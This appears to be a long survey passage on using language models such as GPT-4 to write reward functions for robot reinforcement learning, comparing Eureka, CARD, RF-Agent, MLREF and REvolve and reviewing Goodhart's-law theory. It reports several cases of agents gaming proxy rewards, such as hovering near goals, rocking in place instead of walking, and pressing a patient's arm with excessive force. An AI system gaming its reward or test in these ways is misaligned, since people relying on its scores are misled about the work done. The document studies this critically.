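Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was just reproducing human rewards. They computed Eureka's reward and the expert's reward for every step of a training run and correlated the two. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's but performed better, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative. They conclude that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition.

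At least one of the negative cases has a duller explanation. It is another reward for the hand that turns an object, with a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45. The part of it that depends on orientation is

$$e^{-0.5\,\min(d,\;1-d)} .$$

GPT-4 wrote in the code that taking the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but $d$ can be negative. An object half a turn away from the target ($d = 0$) earns 1.00, the same as a perfectly aligned one with $d = 1$. A perfectly aligned object with $d = -1$ earns 1.65, the maximum. So the reward does favour alignment, but only in one of its two numerical forms, $d = -1$. This looks more like a mistake that happened to work well in training than a new principle. The low correlations therefore aren't good evidence that GPT-4 had an insight, even where the fitness is high.

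### What later methods changed

Eureka's design raises the question of how much search a good language model needs. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used almost no search. GPT-4 wrote one reward from a compact Python description of the environment, and if the program crashed, it got the error message and fixed the code. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained on expert rewards in both success and learning speed. As with Eureka, the learning algorithm's settings suited the expert rewards. Harder tasks, such as reliably stacking one cube on another, needed more than one attempt, and the method relied on people's comments to improve the reward.

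Eureka uses much of its compute to train an agent on every candidate reward. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which screens candidates before training. After one ordinary round of training, CARD stores successful and failed runs. Whenever the language model revises the reward, CARD recalculates the total reward for each stored run. If the successful runs don't score higher than the failed ones in at least about 80 percent of cases, CARD skips training and returns the reward to the language model with an explanation. This check resembles the trajectory alignment coefficient, but uses a success flag instead of a person's ranking.

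CARD's rewards matched or beat expert ones on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. It used an average of about 14,000 language-model tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka.

The screening has a weakness, however. A successful run often ends early, which gives it less time to collect reward, so CARD compares rewards per step:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the run. But the agent maximises the sum, not the average. Suppose a run succeeds after 50 steps at 0.8 per step, while another hovers near the goal for 200 steps at 0.5 per step and never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the averages are 0.63 and 0.22, so the reward passes the check. The sums are about 32 and 43, so the agent does better by hovering. In tasks that end on success, then, CARD can approve a reward that invites hacking. The training that follows would normally expose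 it, since the success rate would be low, but the check itself would not.

Another group of methods tries to make better use of each training run. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, point out that Eureka throws away everything except its latest best reward. RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree, in which each branch is a history of revisions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs, to choose which reward to revise next. At each fork it picks the child with the highest value of

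$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right).$$

$Q$ reflects the fitness of a reward and of its descendants, and $N$ counts visits. The square root favours rarely visited branches. If the parent has 20 visits, the square root is about 2.5 for a child with one visit and 0.8 for a child with ten. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. It helps early in the search, when every candidate has a fitness near zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on.

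The language model then makes one of five kinds of edit:

- changing the structure of the reward
- changing its weights
- borrowing components from the best rewards elsewhere in the tree
- reasoning from the history of the branch
- writing something deliberately different

Gao and colleagues also recognise that the code may not match the language model's stated idea, as in the spinning penalty, and add a step to correct such mismatches.

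Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, go further and keep the components instead of whole rewards. They also describe a method from 2025 called R*, which swaps parts between reward programs by cutting and joining their syntax trees and then tunes the numbers separately using preferences. In MLREF, a reward is a weighted sum of named modules,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k} w_k\, m_k(s,a),$$

and the modules live in a pool that persists from round to round. A module's weight depends partly on the language model's opinion of it and partly on how closely the module's reward tracked fitness during earlier training. If none of the new versions of the pool comes close to the best result so far, MLREF goes back to the previous pool.

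Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on 17 of Eureka's tasks. All three used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and trained on about 80 candidates per task.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average human-normalised score, 7 Isaac Gym tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Average success rate, 10 two-handed tasks | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Tasks on which the method had the highest mean | 8 | 3 | 6 |

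On average, MLREF is ahead by 25 percent on the first group and 7 percent on the second. But Eureka, the oldest method, came first on more individual tasks than either of its successors. An average above 3 also means that Liu and colleagues can't have capped each task's score at 3, so a task with a small denominator can have a large effect on the average. MLREF's most striking gain was on opening a cabinet, where it succeeded 99.7 percent of the time and RF-Agent 70 percent. On several other tasks, the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

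The choice of language model mattered more than any of MLREF's components. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o cut average performance on three test tasks to 41 percent of the original, while removing the module pool cut it to 73 percent. So at least some of the progress since 2023 probably comes from better language models and would have happened with a simpler search too.

Liu and colleagues also saw the search overfit. They selected rewards after short training runs and tested the selected rewards in runs nearly seven times as long. With the full method, the reward that did best in the short runs also did best in the long ones on all three test tasks. When they removed a component of the method, the search often picked rewards that did well in the short runs but worse than expected in the long ones.

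More searching doesn't always produce better rewards. When Sun and colleagues tested CARD on nine tasks, a third round of revision lowered performance considerably on two of them, perhaps because the reward was already good and the language model kept changing it. *R^2E* (2026), which splits the language model's work among an explorer, a guardian and an evolver, still lists when to stop and how to learn from failed rewards as open problems.

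Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, restrict the form of the reward so that it can't introduce certain loopholes at all. The language model divides the task into stages and writes a function $\Phi(s)$ that estimates how far along the agent is. The agent doesn't receive $\Phi$ itself as reward. It receives the change in $\Phi$, plus a bonus $B$ for success:

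$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + B \cdot [\text{success}].$$

This is potential-based shaping, the special form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that almost everything cancels when the shaping terms are added up over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first term shrinks toward zero over a long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^T$ is below 0.01 after 500 steps. The second term depends only on where the agent starts. That leaves the bonus for success. An agent that stops at 90 percent progress and waits would earn 0.9 per step if the reward were $\Phi$. Under the potential-based reward it earns $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.009$ per step, so waiting slightly lowers its return.

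On two hard tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, this method succeeded almost every time, while the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. Besides a different reward, the method's agents also received a description of the current stage as an input. When Zhang and colleagues removed this description, the agents learned more slowly but still did better than with Text2Reward's rewards.

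Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on $\Phi$ directly. The success rate rose and then fell, while the reward per episode kept going up. One would expect this pattern from reward hacking, although they don't describe what the agents were doing. The result suggests that the form of a generated reward matters a good deal, even with the same language model and the same idea of progress. But the potential-based form only ensures that the shaping doesn't change which policies do best on the success test. If an agent can pass the test without doing the task, potential-based shaping will help it learn to pass that way.

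### When one measure both guides and grades

A search can discard a flawed reward only if the resulting failure lowers the agent's score on the metric $F$. If an agent scores well on $F$ but fails the intended objective, as in CoastRunners, the search keeps the reward, and a benchmark that uses the same $F$ counts the result as a success. A higher score alone therefore can't show that the agents hack less.

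In the Kettle task, for example, GPT-4 was told that the hands should pour the water into the bucket, but $F$ counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. An agent that holds the spout there without tipping the kettle passes. The improvement from 0.11 to 0.91 therefore shows that the agents learned to bring the spout to the bucket, but not that they poured. RF-Agent's reward achieved a perfect 1.000 on this task in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, but that score doesn't show whether the agents poured either.

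Faust and colleagues found a real example in 2019 when they watched videos of their agents. In one task, a humanoid lying on the ground has to stand up as tall as possible. They searched for rewards once with the benchmark's standard return as the fitness function and once with the height reached. The first search did better on the standard return, but its agent had learned to jump and fall over in a loop. The agent from the second search rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling, so neither agent stood up properly.

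The main results for Eureka, CARD and MLREF are task metrics, with no separate count of unwanted behaviour. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want, and in a side experiment they used people's written comments for guidance instead.

Text2Reward comes closer to an independent check, because no fitness function guided the design of its rewards for six movements of simulated robots, such as a backflip. No expert reward existed for these movements, so Xie and colleagues watched 100 attempts at each and agreed on which had succeeded. The success rates ranged from 94 to 100 percent. But the researchers were judging their own work, they counted successes and not side effects, and they had no human-written rewards to compare with. Success also depended on how one interpreted the instruction. In a demonstration where a four-legged robot had to lie down, the first reward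 led it to lie the wrong way up, and a user had to point this out.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, separated the two roles more cleanly. GPT-3 supplied the reward by reading a description of what had happened and answering whether it fitted the user's wishes. In one game, an agent had to accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money on behalf of a user who would, for example, turn down anything under 30 percent. The researchers wrote this rule as a function but kept it out of the prompt and used it only to grade the trained agent. Across all the experiments, agents trained this way were on average 35 percent more accurate than those trained with baseline methods, such as a reward model trained on the same few examples. This is evidence that GPT-3's rewards can capture intended objectives better than those baselines, at least in small games.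 The baselines were also automated, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-3's rewards led to less hacking than rewards written by people.

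## The view that automation moves the error into the measure of success

A search like Eureka's can't start until someone has written the fitness function $F$, and the main argument against automated reward design begins there. It has three premises:

1. The search looks for the reward function whose policy scores highest on $F$.
2. $F$ is itself a proxy for the intended objective.
3. The harder a search selects on a proxy, the more it favours candidates that exploit the proxy's errors.

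If all three are true, automation moves reward hacking from the reward function, which the search can fix, to the fitness function, which it can't. A more thorough search may also make the hacking worse.

The first premise is close to a definition. It covers methods without access to a benchmark score, because they must still rank their candidates by some measure, and that measure is $F$. The other two premises need more support.

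### From the reward to the fitness function

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which anyone able to write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward function just as easily. This seems right for driving, where a formula for good performance has to weigh crashes against delays, which is where the published driving rewards went wrong. It is less convincing for stacking bricks, where a test for a finished stack takes one line of code, but an arm trained on that test alone learned nothing. A reward has to guide an agent that can't yet do the task, while a fitness function only has to detect success. So the dilemma applies mainly to tasks where success is hard to define.

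One proposed solution is to have a language model write the fitness function too. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call Eureka's fitness function a human-engineered "oracle" and try to do without it. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the machine and the task. Language models write candidate rewards and, after training, the metrics that rank the results. But these metrics are still proxies, based on a language model's interpretation of the description, and the description itself can be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, reports inaccurate task descriptions in its own experiments. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average candidate fails, so LEARN-Opt needs several runs to find a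 good one and depends heavily on the metric used to choose it.

*A Bird's-Eye View* also has the most direct evidence that benchmark fitness functions can reward unintended behavior. Its researchers rebuilt published search methods in one framework and compared six of them on four sets of simulated tasks. Two of the researchers then rated videos of the trained policies. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the published examples flail frantically. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned comparable scores. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons,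 roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

This is good evidence for the second premise, since rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling. It is weaker evidence for the third. The raters chose the lowest option for naturalness in 70 of their 73 HumanoidBench ratings, so low-scoring policies looked about as odd as high-scoring ones, and selection may not have favoured the oddness. People also wrote the reference rewards, so the search inherited a human mistake.

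### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

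A proxy reward $R_1$ and a true reward $R_2$ are unhackable if no switch from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Consider two proxies, one that counts the attic and the bedroom and one that counts only the attic:

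| What the robot cleans | True return | Attic-and-bedroom proxy | Attic-only proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen every day, attic on 90 percent of days | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Any improvement under that proxy is then worth at least 1, which is enough to cover any loss from leaving the kitchen uncleaned. In the third row, the robot can skip a room at random, and the same proxy becomes hackable. The robot can trade a tenth of a room that the proxy counts for a whole room that it doesn't, so the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above a policy that is worth almost twice as much to the owner.

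Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones. But if a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies in the set differently and doesn't give them all the same return.

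Which proxies are safe depends on which policies are in the set, and the designers have to write $F$ before a reward search has produced any of them. This problem remains even though the search compares at most a few hundred trained policies and so might seem to be the finite case.

A proxy can be hackable under the theorem and still produce good results when optimised. For example, a robot that fully maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans both rooms, which gives the owner at least 2 out of 3. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse than some base policy. So a fitness function will almost always rank some pair of policies differently from the intended objective, but a search may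 never encounter that pair.

### Why true return rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how optimisation can start well and later run into such a disagreement. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies, written $\eta$, is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. Return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The larger the angle between two reward functions' directions, the more they disagree.

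Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the middle of the solid, its path is straight, and the true return rises too if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees. The path eventually hits a side, because no frequency can fall below zero. It must then follow that side, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true return. With each turn, the path gains less proxy return for the distance it covers, and a fall in true return becomes more likely.

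A robot with a single decision is enough to see this. It can leave the dirt on the floor, sweep it under the rug or sweep it up, which are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the owner. The proxy measures how fast visible dirt disappears and gives 0, 2 and 1. Within the space of possible policies, the two rewards are 60 degrees apart. Training starts from a random choice:

| Stage | Leave it | Under the rug | Sweep it up | Proxy return | True return |
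| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| At the side | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, training makes the robot less likely to leave dirt where it is and more likely to hide it, and both the proxy return and the true return rise. Once the robot has stopped leaving dirt in place, the proxy return can only rise if the robot sweeps up less, so the true return falls back to its starting value.

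Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designers have to know that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training then stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step would give

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert .$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. $M R_1$ is the part of the proxy's direction that lies within the space of possible policies, and in the example its length is $\sqrt2$. With $\theta$ at 60 degrees, the threshold is about 1.22. The first stretch gains 0.67 over a distance of 0.47, a rate of 1.41, which is above the threshold, so training continues. The second stretch gains 0.33 over the same distance, a rate of 0.71, which is below it, so training stops at the side, where the true return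 peaks.

The rule is cautious because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle. Even if the proxy had been exactly right, designers who could only guarantee that it was within 60 degrees of the true reward would have stopped at 1.67 when 2 was available. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial worlds such as grids and trees, where the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule. The return never fell when they applied it, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. The proxies were blends of the true reward and an unrelated random one, so the 19.3 percent isn't an estimate of how often the return would fall in engineering projects.

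The rule is hard to apply to reward search because nobody knows the angle between a robot benchmark's $F$ and what its users want. It does suggest distrusting small gains in $F$ that come with large changes in behaviour. Those may be more common late in a search, because *A Bird's-Eye View* reports diminishing returns from additional rounds.

### Choosing the best of 80

A reward search, however, trains separate candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so a simple model of selection describes it better than smooth climbing does. Let a candidate's measured fitness be $F = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is the measurement error. Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the search draws 80 independent candidates, the number in one Eureka run.

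Measured fitness then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The largest of 80 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.43, so the winner's measured fitness averages $1.41 \times 2.43 \approx 3.43$. The formula for how much of that is real appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With means of zero it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid F = f] = f \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{f}{2}.$$

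The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.72, and the other half of its score is error. That is still far better than a random candidate's expected value of 0. A person who tries four rewards, as participants in the gridworld study typically did, would end up with a measured fitness of 1.46 and a true value of 0.73. Under these assumptions, the third premise holds because the automated search overstates its result by more than the person does, but more searching does no harm because the result is also better.

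The halving depends on the errors being as large as the real differences. If their standard deviation were half as large, 80 percent of the winner's score would be real. The shape of the errors matters more. Suppose one candidate in 100 happens to find an exploit that gives it a measured fitness of 10 and a true value of 0, while the rest behave as before:

| Candidates | True value of the winner, normal errors only | Chance that an exploit wins | True value of the winner, with exploits |
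| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 1.72 | 55% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 2.10 | 98% | 0.04 |

Now a search twenty times as large as the person's gains almost nothing over the person's, and five such searches together do much worse than the person. The exploits are a crude version of heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a cutoff returns to the average as the cutoff rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound, that expected value grows without limit.

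*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can be when the errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive. Even at a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about 14 percent. Keeping one candidate in 80 would require a correlation of about 0.9999, which no robot benchmark is likely to have.

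Error and true value are probably not independent either, because an agent that is exploiting the test isn't doing the task. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With normal distributions of equal spread, the winner's expected true value is still half its score. But they also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be larger where the true value is lower. In that case, strong selection drives the true value to its minimum, not just to its average.

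It is an open question whether fitness functions for robots have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two language reward models, but this is little evidence about physics simulators. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. A fitness function based on speed or distance could well produce more such surprises.

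A defender of search can object that choosing among 80 candidates is weak selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied much stronger selection, with language models instead of robots. They used one large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and used a small one to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. The true score rose at first and fell only under heavier selection. They measured the strength of selection by how far it shifts the distribution of answers, which for the best of $n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That gives 3.4 for 80 candidates and about 10 for 60,000.

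But this understates the pressure in a reward search. Eureka's five restarts multiply the number of candidates, and within a run each round revises the last winner, so if an exploit wins the first round, the next four build on it. Candidates within a round probably resemble one another, which reduces the pressure somewhat. Researchers also select among search methods by benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View* tried 24 configurations on four tasks to arrive at its method. Ma and colleagues did retrain each final reward five times, which keeps a winner's lucky training run out of the comparison, but retraining does not remove an exploit that the reward reliably teaches.

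### Success tests and checking by eye

The argument is weaker where $F$ is a plain success test, as in all 20 of Eureka's two-handed tasks. A yes-or-no test gives no partial credit for an agent to collect by circling or hovering. It also limits an exploit's score to 100 percent, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic result. The ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View* fit this. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks with success tests, human judgements of whether the robot had done the task correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78, compared with 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for HumanoidBench. But Meta-World's tasks are also easier to judge from a video, so the success tests may not be the reason for the higher correlation.

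The ceiling on the success rate protects the search only if policies that do the task as intended can reach it. On a hard task, the best such candidate might succeed 60 percent of the time while another passes the test 95 percent of the time without doing the task, and the search would keep the second. When several candidates pass every time, the test can't separate the ones that did the job well from the ones that did it badly. A test of where objects end up also doesn't measure how they got there, including how hard the robot pressed.

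Another objection is that checking behaviour is easier than specifying it. Someone who can't define walking in a formula can still see that a humanoid rocking in place isn't walking. They could look at what the search produced, add whatever $F$ missed and run the search again. The regress from reward to fitness function would then end with a person's judgement, which nobody has to write down in advance. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers validate a learned policy before deploying it.

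This works for failures that people can see, but the force on the patient's arm doesn't show up in a video, and the speed of a humanoid with a strange gait is hard to estimate. The two raters agreed closely about whether robots had completed their tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 overall, but two people watching the same video can miss the same thing. The low correlations with benchmark scores don't show whether the raters or the scores were wrong, since at least the walking and crawling scores were themselves faulty. People who look only at the final winner can reject an exploit, but the search may have discarded a runner-up that didn't use one several rounds earlier.

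## The view that people should judge the behaviour

If a search discards good candidates before anyone has looked at them, one remedy is to have people judge the policies in every round. On this view, human judgement should replace the fitness function $F$, not just check what it selects, because good behaviour is easier to recognise than to specify.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two video clips. Making these judgements took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, which mostly rewarded rotating backwards, with some extra reward for height. It also produced backflips, but the researchers found them much less elegant.

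Some methods use people's judgements of behaviour to choose among reward programs written by a language model. Others train a network on these judgements and use its output as the reward.

### How REvolve works

REvolve, the system by Hazra and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to put people in the place of the fitness function. As in Eureka, a version of GPT-4 writes reward programs and revises them after training. But REvolve keeps many programs alive at once, and people decide which ones are worth keeping. A search goes through these steps:

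1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from a description of the task and a list of available variables, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the road. REvolve trains a policy on each program and distributes the programs at random over 13 sub-populations.
2. Evaluators watch pairs of videos of different policies, each 30 to 40 seconds long. They pick the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs improvement.
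3. REvolve turns the choices into a rating for each policy, and the ticked boxes into a written comment.
4. To make a new program, REvolve picks a sub-population and then one or two parents from it, favouring high ratings both times. Half the time GPT-4 mutates a single parent by changing one component of its reward. Otherwise it performs a crossover, combining the best components of two parents. It sees the evaluators' comments in either case.
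5. After training and rating the policies for 16 new programs, REvolve keeps each program that rates at least as high as the average of its sub-population.

Steps 4 and 5 then repeat. The sub-populations develop separately so that one early success can't take over the search, though programs occasionally migrate between them.

The ratings come from the Elo system, familiar from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected score of $A$ against $B$ is

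$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}},$$

and after the comparison the rating of $A$ changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two new policies, the winner gains 16 points. A policy at 1600 has an expected score of 0.76 against one at 1400, so it gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing. Because evaluators also compare policies from different generations, the ratings share one scale throughout the search.

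The comments tell GPT-4 what to change. In one published example, evaluators approved of a car's lane keeping, speed and collision avoidance, but not its steering. The reward already had a bonus for smooth steering, which depended on the standard deviation $s$ of the last four steering actions. GPT-4 squared the deviation:

$$e^{-T s/0.1} \quad\longrightarrow\quad e^{-T s^2/0.1^2}.$$

With $T = 1$, a slight wobble of $s = 0.05$ now earns 0.78 instead of 0.61, and erratic steering at $s = 0.2$ earns 0.02 instead of 0.14. This matches GPT-4's stated aim of tolerating small corrections and penalising large swings. But its prediction that the change would also give the learner a sharper gradient is wrong for the worst drivers. A car that improves from $s = 0.3$ to $s = 0.25$ now gains 0.002 per step instead of 0.03. The evaluators had correctly identified the fault, but the edit may have made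 it harder for a badly swerving car to learn to steer smoothly.

Hazra and colleagues ran seven generations of 16 programs. In each generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs apiece, for 1,400 comparisons in total. In the driving simulator, a generation took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so the researchers ran only two random seeds.

### Which policies people preferred

A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies from each method on three simulated tasks: driving a car, running with a humanoid body and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka and REvolve in automatic versions, which replace the evaluators with a hand-written fitness function and a record of the reward's components. The baseline was a reward function designed by experts.

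The results are Elo ratings, which the formula above converts into expected preference rates. In driving, REvolve with human feedback reached 1575 and the expert reward reached 1397. The 178-point gap means evaluators should prefer REvolve's policy in about 74 percent of comparisons ($1/(1+10^{-178/400})$), counting a tie as half.

| Expected preference over the expert reward's policy | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
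| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka, automatic measure | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| Eureka, human feedback | 64% | 70% | 65% |
| REvolve, automatic measure | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| REvolve, human feedback | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Human feedback helped both methods on every task. In driving, though, much of REvolve's lead comes from its search. Based on the ratings, evaluators would be expected to prefer REvolve with human feedback to REvolve without it only 57 percent of the time.

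These percentages are not counts of what evaluators chose. A rating moves by less than 32 points per comparison, so after a limited number of comparisons, the gaps between ratings can still understate how strongly evaluators preferred one driver to another. That may be why an expert human driver, rated 1586, is only 11 points above REvolve.

The human-feedback versions also did better on the hand-written fitness functions, even though the automatic versions selected for those scores and the human evaluators didn't. The best driving reward scored 0.84 with human feedback and 0.81 without, and the humanoid ran at an average speed of 5.67 compared with 4.71. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the comments gave GPT-4 more detail to work with than a single automatic measure did.

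In a smaller study, people's preferences differed from the metric. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run using only a person's written comments on its behaviour in place of Eureka's automatic feedback. They showed 20 people unfamiliar with the work a video of this humanoid and a video of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, in random order. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower. Its gait was steadier and looked safer, as the commenter had asked. Because the task's metric is speed, this is fairly direct evidence that human judgement can capture something a fitness function leaves out.

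A preference for a steady gait doesn't show how often either humanoid hacked its reward. The faster humanoid may have been doing exactly what its designers asked for, and in REvolve's comparisons, both policies in a pair, or neither, might be exploiting their rewards.

REvolve's results are less impressive in new surroundings. Hazra and colleagues trained new cars from scratch on the best rewards in two other simulated environments, where an episode ends early if the car crashes or breaks a speed limit. With a different landscape and similar traffic, the car trained on REvolve's reward lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 710 for the expert reward. In dense traffic it lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the expert reward and all 1,000 for the human driver. The hand-written fitness function reflects only a small part of this gap, scoring REvolve's car 0.68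 and the human driver 0.75.

Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. The reward may also have contributed. In the published code for REvolve's best driving reward, the penalty is 100 for a collision and 10 for each step below 4.5 metres per second. The final line limits the total for any step to between −1 and 1, so a collision gives −1 and ends the episode, while standing still gives −1 at every step. A car that crashes immediately therefore gets a higher total reward than one that stays parked. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test had a similar fault. Evaluators cannot notice this fault by watching a car drive well down an open road.

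### Training a reward model on preferences

REvolve uses preferences to rank policies that have finished training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an older approach, in which preferences determine the reward itself. Three processes run at the same time: the agent acts and learns from rewards predicted by a reward model, people compare pairs of clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward model learns to predict their choices.

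The reward model assigns a number $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each observation and action. Let $S_A$ be the sum of these numbers over clip $A$, and $S_B$ the sum over clip $B$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the Elo formula is the same function on a different scale. If the rewards sum to 3 for clip $A$ and 2 for clip $B$, the predicted probability that the person chooses $A$ is 73 percent. Training adjusts the network to reduce $-\log \hat P$ for the clip the person chose, which is 0.31 if they chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$. The learned rewards are the values that best fit the choices, so no one has to score a behaviour numerically.

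People make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 percent of answers are random. The predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip then never goes above 95 percent, and one careless answer can't add more than $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the training loss. They also train several copies of the model on different samples of the data and ask people about the clips for which the copies' predictions differ most.

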